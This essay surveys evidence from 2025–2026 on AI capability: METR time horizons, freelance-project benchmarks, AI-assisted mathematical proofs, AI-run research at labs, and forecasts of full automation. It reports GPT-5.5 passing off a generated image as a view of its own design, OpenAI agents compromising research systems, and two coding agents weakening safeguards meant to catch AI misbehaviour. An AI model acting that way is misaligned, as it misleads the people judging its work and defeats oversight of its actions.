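1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed.
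2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is the point where the chance is 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as *P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)*, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the system has an 80% chance at a ten-hour task and a 33% chance at an eighty-hour one. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are in human time, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

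GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that any measured horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability.

METR then lengthened the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results on 20 November. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an account in The Information. The horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven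 months over the whole period since GPT-2.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for error in the human times, including attempts in which the person failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

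AI ability can also improve unevenly while the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

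METR acknowledges several limits of its time-horizon measurements. The tasks are nearly all about software, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a freelancer new to the project two hours, and someone who already knows the project may need much less. GPT-5's results also varied among software tasks of similar length. On those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

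METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in mid-2025, time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, and that both were lengthening at similar rates. That gap is five to seven doublings, which took about two years at the pace of the time. So if AI had to reach a given level in its weaker fields as well as its best ones, the crossing would start about two years later.

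Naam (2026) thinks the horizons mislead even in AI research, as he explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both kinds of figure can be correct because they cover different tasks, and only METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained.

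Time horizons are relevant to autonomy, which is part of what defenders require. They are of little use for comparing AI systems with the village idiot, because the scale is based on how long trained programmers take to complete tasks. The village idiot would start at the bottom of that scale, unable to do most of the tasks even in a year. An untrained genius would start there too, but might then learn to program.

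### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures autonomy outside software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real projects from 23 fields of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, for more than $140,000. The AI has to produce the finished product from the client's brief and files. Human judges compare it with the professional's version, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

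*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, and the best system at the time completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now.

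The Center for AI Safety tried hard not to understate what the models could do, giving each one up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second AI to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 still failed more than four in five projects. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, it produced a model that looked good at first but had crude prongs holding the stone. When asked to design a bathroom in 3D, GPT-5.5 built a misshapen model, then supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own design.

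Automatic marking also misses such flaws. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human judges on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges had accepted 6.3%. To catch the bathroom trick, a judge has to open the design file and look around inside it, and AI is still bad at using design software.

The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. They couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for the models, so METR's time horizon of a working week on software tasks can't be extended to work in general.

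This test compares AI with a trained specialist in each field. No single person, Einstein included, could do well across all 23 fields. The village idiot would score close to zero, so a score of 15.8% doesn't place AI below him, but it does show that AI often can't complete an ordinary commission by itself. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike real jobs. Even a very high score would therefore leave it partly open whether AI can do ordinary work by itself.

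### What an average hides

Defenders of the village-idiot-to-Einstein claim say that language models lacked one essential ability. A total across many abilities can't confirm or refute this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ten-ability score for using an ordinary average, which lets great strength in one ability make up for having none of another.

Other ways of combining the marks give very different results. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten marks) is zero because it scored zero for storing memories. If that mark rose to 1 out of 10, the geometric mean would rise to 49%, while the average would rise by only one percentage point. Judging GPT-5 by its weakest mark also gives zero, but by that standard a blind person would lack general intelligence.

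The right rule for combining scores on different abilities depends on the work. Suppose a project needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that is 99% reliable at four of them and 5% reliable at the fifth averages 80%, yet it finishes fewer than one project in twenty. If a person supplies the fifth ability, it finishes 96%. If developers instead raise the AI's own reliability at the fifth ability to 90%, its average rises only to 97%, but the share of projects it finishes alone rises from 5% to 86%.

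In a case like this, critics can correctly say that the AI has been well above ordinary people on average for years, and defenders can correctly say that it couldn't work alone until its last gap closed, and then crossed most of the range at once. But the defenders' argument only works if nothing else can make up for the missing ability. A model that can't store memories, for example, can keep written notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's games and as a person with amnesia can.

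Judgment is a more promising candidate for the missing ability, because notes can't replace it. METR saw signs of weak judgment in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. METR tested judgment separately in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

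These results isolate one ability and show that it is weak in systems that excel at almost everything a computer can check, as a defender would hope. The failure is good evidence that the models lack something that able researchers have. But most adults couldn't design a test that METR's researchers would want to use, and the village idiot certainly couldn't. To show that AI hasn't yet reached the bottom of the human range, a defender needs to identify an ability that the models lack and even the least able person has.

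## Research done by AI systems

Defenders of the village-idiot-to-Einstein claim often name original research as something language models can't do. By the end of 2026 the models were doing a good deal of it, usually on problems that people had posed and sometimes with an expert guiding them. Whether AI can produce first-rank research, such as a proof that the best mathematicians had looked for and missed, is a separate question from whether it can run research without people, which includes deciding what to work on and noticing when an approach is failing. Many competent scientists run their own projects for decades and never get a first-rank result.

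### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous result so far, and a person had a large part in it. Levent Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account, in which he began in an easier mathematical setting and steered towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the four-page note in which Alpöge announced the result. He wrote there that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", and that the method also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

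Alpöge supplied the direction, and Claude supplied at least one idea that the proof needed. If a human colleague had suggested the same idea, people would call it original research. But we can't tell from this whether Claude would have found the right setting by itself.

Alpöge released the code before writing a paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. More than 175,000 modules, the separate pieces of the code, passed formal checks, and according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) these included checks by two independent verifiers. The checks and the Lean community's certification together establish that the proof is correct. We have to rely on Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work.

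Anthropic had tried the problem earlier in the year with less expert guidance. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, an infinite family of numbers, all lie on a certain line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude failed to prove it but unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude, drawing on decades of their work, raised the figure to 67.2%.

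Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof. Even a figure of 100% wouldn't have settled it, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave out rare exceptions.

Alpöge and Claude had a full proof about fifteen weeks later. Alpöge's expert guidance may well be why this attempt succeeded, but he may also have used a stronger model, so comparing the two attempts can't show how much his guidance helped.

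### Results that needed less steering

Other results from the same few weeks involved less human guidance. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about data. It means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer such a question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

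The company used its own research system, which ran an Anthropic model that isn't public. The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

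On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. An example of the problem is finding the cheapest set of cable links that joins a group of towns, given the cost of each possible link. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades.

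The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson quoted them that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory about the statistics of class groups. A team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. Radar Digital reported this in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

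| Result | Where the problem came from | What people did | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge guided the search over months | Lean, and the Lean community |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Two computer scientists | Set up a research system, which found the proof on the third day | Lean, and human experts |
| Minimum spanning tree | A question open for decades | Verified, simplified and clarified the AI's ideas | The three human authors |
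| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Predictions from the 1980s | Pagano guided a team of AI agents | A computer check of the main theorems |

These cases show that AI can produce first-rank results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For the minimum spanning tree result, it supplied nearly all the ideas.

These results are weaker evidence about whether AI can run research, because people had posed all four problems long before. When a problem is famous, somebody has already noticed that it matters and stated it precisely, and others have found which easy approaches fail. An AI that had to find its own questions would lose time on some that turned out to be trivial or hopeless, as human researchers do. Three days is also short for a research project, even if the system got more done in that time than people had in years.

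### How many famous problems AI has solved

Four cases could be unrepresentative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, provides a systematic count. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then checks which have been solved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the pace was sixteen times that of the record year.

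The ranking makes it hard to pick only the problems that suit AI. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So most of the AI results didn't come from counterexamples, where a single lucky find can refute a conjecture.

However, mentions measure a problem's fame, not its difficulty, and a problem counts the same whether a mathematician guided the AI for months or typed one sentence.

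Even when a computer has confirmed that a proof is valid, it can be hard to establish where the ideas came from. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Humans had also published a good deal of work in the area. In 2013, for example, the mathematicians Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder to look for a breakdown in the related Euler equations, according to Quanta Magazine.

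The 377 results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence of work without an expert guide, since most came from a single prompt. They also needed a lot of checking because so many were published at once, which is unusual in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) records that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error, a kind of mistake mathematicians also make, had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day and fixed more later that month.

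### Agents inside OpenAI

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. Research on AI itself has less clear-cut results, but it is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since he expected the leap to begin once an AI could keep improving itself.

OpenAI has published two accounts of AI systems doing research within the company. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

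The second account, OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* report (2026), estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | Period | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
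| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs trained models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Doubling the length of a task lowered the October success rate by 11 percentage points, while the success rates for watching a training run and for writing the code that serves a model differed by 54 points.

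OpenAI warned that the rise since March may not be due entirely to better agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give them. The figures would overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and understate it if they began handing over vaguer tasks of the same length.

These numbers are much lower than METR's tests would suggest, since GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in those tests that take a person about a week. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures by task length gives a time horizon of a little over two hours on OpenAI's own research. Ramez Naam had found a similar gap between METR's chart and the companies' internal figures. His objection is a strong one here, because a researcher's real tasks are more like OpenAI's than like METR's, which are tidy and self-contained.

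It is a weaker objection to the trend. The same calculation for March gives about fifty minutes, so if the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same, the horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The Rundown AI reports that in October the agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and EconoTimes reports a figure of $23,000 for the heaviest tenth of users. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents. This is good evidence that the agents are valuable, but not that they can work independently, because people may also value a tool such as a spreadsheet that much when it can't do the job alone.

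### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In September, it estimated that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. This definition requires less independence than the word "leads" suggests. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs it, tests the repair, and asks an engineer to decide whether to put the repair into use.

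The index gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, so Claude can't reach 26% by doing many small tasks. But the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If those ratings were always too generous, the index would be too high throughout, but that wouldn't easily explain its growth from under 1% to 26% unless the ratings also became more generous over those six months.

Measures of output can be more misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, with the engineers directing and reviewing the work. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

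Leading a quarter of the work doesn't speed up research very much by itself. Suppose Claude did its 26% in no time and people took as long as before over the rest. The work would take 74% of the time it used to take, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. Even if Claude did 90% of the work instantly, progress would be at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the last tenth. OpenAI expects this problem too, and writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. (The real effect could exceed 1.35 times, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.)

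### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

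The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before that, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for this last, lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

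METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A more ordinary explanation would be that Anthropic had used more computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered this explanation for an earlier jump, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the trend, and suggested that such a jump might be temporary. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration it measured. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

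Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own statements had also been more cautious in public than in private. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator in the private report implied 1.97. The agreement with METR's 1.9 is only mildly reassuring, since METR worked from Anthropic's data.

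METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

All of this concerns the speed of progress on well-specified tasks. A laboratory can work twice as fast with AI and still need all its researchers.

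### The work that people still do

OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying humans "are still central to AI development".

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text. Planning may be more important than that fraction suggests, because a person who spends an hour choosing a project and a month programming it also writes very little about the choice, even though it may matter more than anything else they do that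 month.

Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents often succeeded because someone corrected them. These tasks are also much shorter than the projects an independent researcher has to manage, which last several months.

In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", worthless material that AI produces in bulk. When discussing ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within about three months, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions of a small sample of ideas, but they suggest that people's lead in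 ideas is shrinking faster than their lead in judgment.

People may also stay in charge for reasons other than the agents' lack of ability. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It paused part of its training and later resumed it under tighter restrictions. In October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to catch bad behaviour by AI. A company that can't trust its agents will supervise them even when they could finish the work alone. So the agents could do more research unsupervised than the small amount they do now, though nobody outside these companies knows how much more.

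Needing direction doesn't place a researcher near the bottom of the human range either. Supervisors often pick a doctoral student's problem and redirect the student when they go wrong. We regard this as a stage in a scientist's training, not as evidence that the student lacks general intelligence.

This is a problem for anyone who says the crossing from village idiot to Einstein starts with autonomous research. By that definition, AI hasn't reached the village idiot yet, even though it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and supplied the main ideas for the new spanning-tree algorithm. A system with uneven abilities could do that, but the forecast was that AI would pass the village idiot first and Einstein soon afterwards. Instead, AI has done some of Einstein's kind of work before it can do autonomous research, which the village idiot never does.

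### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to predict when AI companies will no longer need human researchers. A company reaches the group's milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The milestone tests whether AI can run research, because no people would remain to choose the direction or rescue a failing project.

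Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

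They used several methods, which give different dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of progress in a straight line | By the end of 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

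Staff's estimate of their own speed is the weakest input. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

The earliest date has a different weakness. In most runs of the forecasting model that produce it, AI already had good "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, by September 2026. In the median run, AI's taste matched a typical researcher's. That fits badly with what OpenAI's staff said about their agents' judgment, and with METR's finding that AI models asked to design new tests of AI produced nothing useful. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates came out later.

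The 1.7 figure is also easy to question. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72 to the baseline of 1, which gives about 1.7. METR's estimate for all developers was 1.4, and the same calculation then gives only 1.3. Much of the change in the forecast therefore depends on which of METR's figures one trusts. Kinniment and colleagues warned later that month that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

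In the same weeks, Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz, who lists this warning among the reactions to METR's report, is a little less confident than the forecasters. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people are reacting too strongly to one report after paying too little attention to what the companies had been saying for months.

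The writer Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that a prediction of the largest and fastest change in human history needs very strong evidence. He expects self-improvement to be slower and its results more uneven than the forecasters do. He admits that sceptics have a poor record on what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and it did. He also concedes that the sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of the change, so they give no reason to expect that AI will stop short of running research.

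None of the published figures yet shows an intelligence explosion. If replacing researchers would take another ten years of progress at the old pace, it would take nearly six years at a steady 1.7 times that pace, and about two years and four months if the pace doubled every year from that level. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the period since October 2025, so it is consistent with both a steady faster pace and the early part of an explosion. Lorica reports that METR looked for an obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found none.

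## Whether the defenders' condition has moved

People who deny that language models have general ability have often named something the models couldn't do, and in 2025 and 2026 the models did some of those things. Critics say the sceptics then asked for something harder. The sceptics' posts are dated, so they can help settle whether that is true.

### Three questions to ask of a condition

Three questions help to tell a fair condition from a moved goalpost:

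1. Did the person state the condition before the evidence came in?
2. Does it name something observable that a system could do?
3. Did the same person keep it once systems came close?

Someone moves the goalpost if they name a feat as their condition, see a model perform it, and then replace the feat while keeping their conclusion. If they change their mind instead, they have kept to their condition, as a forecaster should. Each person has to be judged separately, since two people who name different feats haven't contradicted each other.

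The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom many regard as a sceptic about AI hype, easily meets this standard. In March 2025 he bet that by 2030 AI tools would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. He offered three-to-one odds, which made sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes what he said eleven months later: "I now expect to lose this bet." His bet shows that a sceptic could name a usable condition in early 2025, although he wasn't defending Yudkowsky's chart.

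### What four sceptics said, and when

Thane Ruthenis, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes argue that language models lack something essential to general intelligence. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal learning agents, argued the same in early 2025. Ruthenis set out detailed predictions in *A Bear Case* that March.

Of the four, Ruthenis used such doubts most explicitly to defend the chart. In the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's concession, Ruthenis still expected AI to follow it "once we get to actual AGI". Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes and Wyeth were arguing about whether language models would become general or transform the world. Anyone who uses their conditions to defend the chart has to show that the village idiot meets them.

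| Date | Person | What models lacked or wouldn't do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Benson-Tilsen | Originate mathematical concepts, which would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence | Disputed |
| Early 2025 | Wyeth | Had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had no new insight in any science | Models had done both by late 2026 |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Training by trial and reward wouldn't carry over well to work that is hard to check | Has held up fairly well |
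| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Reports of models innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong about the best cases of November 2026 |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Longer reasoning probably wouldn't lead to "math being solved" | AI solved many famous problems, but mathematicians still have work |
| June 2025 | Byrnes | Couldn't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help | In mid-2026 the best model tested failed more than four in five freelance projects |
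| Mid-2025 | Wyeth | Much recent progress was illusory, and METR's time horizons would reveal this before they reached eight hours | Wrong: about a working week by November 2026 |
| September 2025 | Ruthenis | Didn't run the algorithms of a general intelligence | No behaviour could settle it |

Some of Ruthenis's predictions are hard to score. *A Bear Case* expected each new GPT model up to GPT-6 to bring "nothing paradigm-shifting", but it was describing models trained with vastly more computing power, and OpenAI has also used those names for models improved in other ways. GPT-6 still did much more than the essay led readers to expect.

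### Conditions that models met

Wyeth's original condition, which he called a "crucial test", was strict but clear. He wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that mattered to anyone and had written nothing that people would want to read even a year later. He later explained that trivial novelties didn't count, such as working out the value of an expression that nobody had happened to calculate. This clarified the condition more than it added to it, because the original test already required something important.

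He then applied the test case by case. In 2025 GPT-5 supplied a trick for one of Scott Aaronson's research papers. Wyeth was impressed, but less so after Aaronson added that the trick should have been obvious and that a person had found a better one, which also settled a question the paper had left open. Later OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in the theory of machine learning without help. Wyeth thought this might be the first result to pass his test.

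Wyeth also named evidence that would change his mind about where AI was going. In 2025 he wrote that he would "just about convert" if METR's projections held up. By the end of that year he thought his theory of language models was holding up badly, though he still hadn't seen a language model produce a very convincing original insight. In early 2026, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, he conceded a bet on time horizons to Daniel Kokotajlo. He now thought transformative AI would probably arrive very soon.

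That is the opposite of moving a goalpost. It also meant that the argument in *A Bear Case* lost a supporter. The essay compares a language model's abilities to scattered points, which are the problems whose solutions the model saw in training, along with the problems close to them. Ruthenis, who adapted this picture from Wyeth, expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025, but by then Wyeth was moving towards one of those views.

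By August 2026, few could have repeated Wyeth's claim that models had produced no new insights at all. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that language models had made novel discoveries in many fields. It also found that the total rate of discovery was much higher than before for software vulnerabilities and somewhat higher for mathematical results, but had not changed dramatically for optimisations. METR counted only public discoveries, and did so before the largest mathematical releases.

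### Proofs without new ideas

A sceptic can accept that models prove important theorems but deny that this takes general intelligence. Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen both drew this distinction before the results of autumn 2026, so they were not retreating in response to those results.

*A Bear Case* doubted that faster checking of conjectures would produce "paradigm shifts", even in mathematics. But Ruthenis made an exception if mathematics were solved, writing that this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Later in 2025, Ruthenis told Wyeth that models might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures but not for inventing concepts. Success with conjectures would only make them good theorem provers, and would have little bearing on whether they could do research by themselves.

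Those two positions don't fit together well. In March, solving mathematics might have overturned the whole forecast, but a few months later a machine that proved new conjectures would hardly have affected it. Models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad that July. Ruthenis may have meant more by "solved" than proving theorems, such as making every well-posed question easy to answer. The essay doesn't define the word, so it's unclear whether the results of 2026 count, and some suspicion is reasonable.

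*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a post from autumn 2025, explains how a machine could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence. A person can keep only about seven ideas in mind at once, while a language model can work with far more text at a time and has read far more than a person can learn in a lifetime. The model may recall an obscure theorem that fits where a person would have to invent something. The post supposes that such a model could do ten years of a mathematician's work in hours but still couldn't have invented probability theory or quantum mechanics. It gives about an 80% chance that language models will neither become general nor automate even their own improvement.

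This account was given early enough to be fair, but it was already compatible with AI systems producing almost any proof, so the proofs of 2026 barely test it. The test would be whether AI systems produce new concepts.

Benson-Tilsen had named that test too. Around the start of 2026, after AI systems had solved some of Paul Erdős's open problems, someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether this had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate," he answered. He said he had carefully avoided naming "science research" as the missing ability, because the phrase covers both easy and hard work. Programming likewise includes both adjusting a web page and inventing a genuinely new algorithm. He said he would be surprised, perhaps alarmed, if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building new theory on them.

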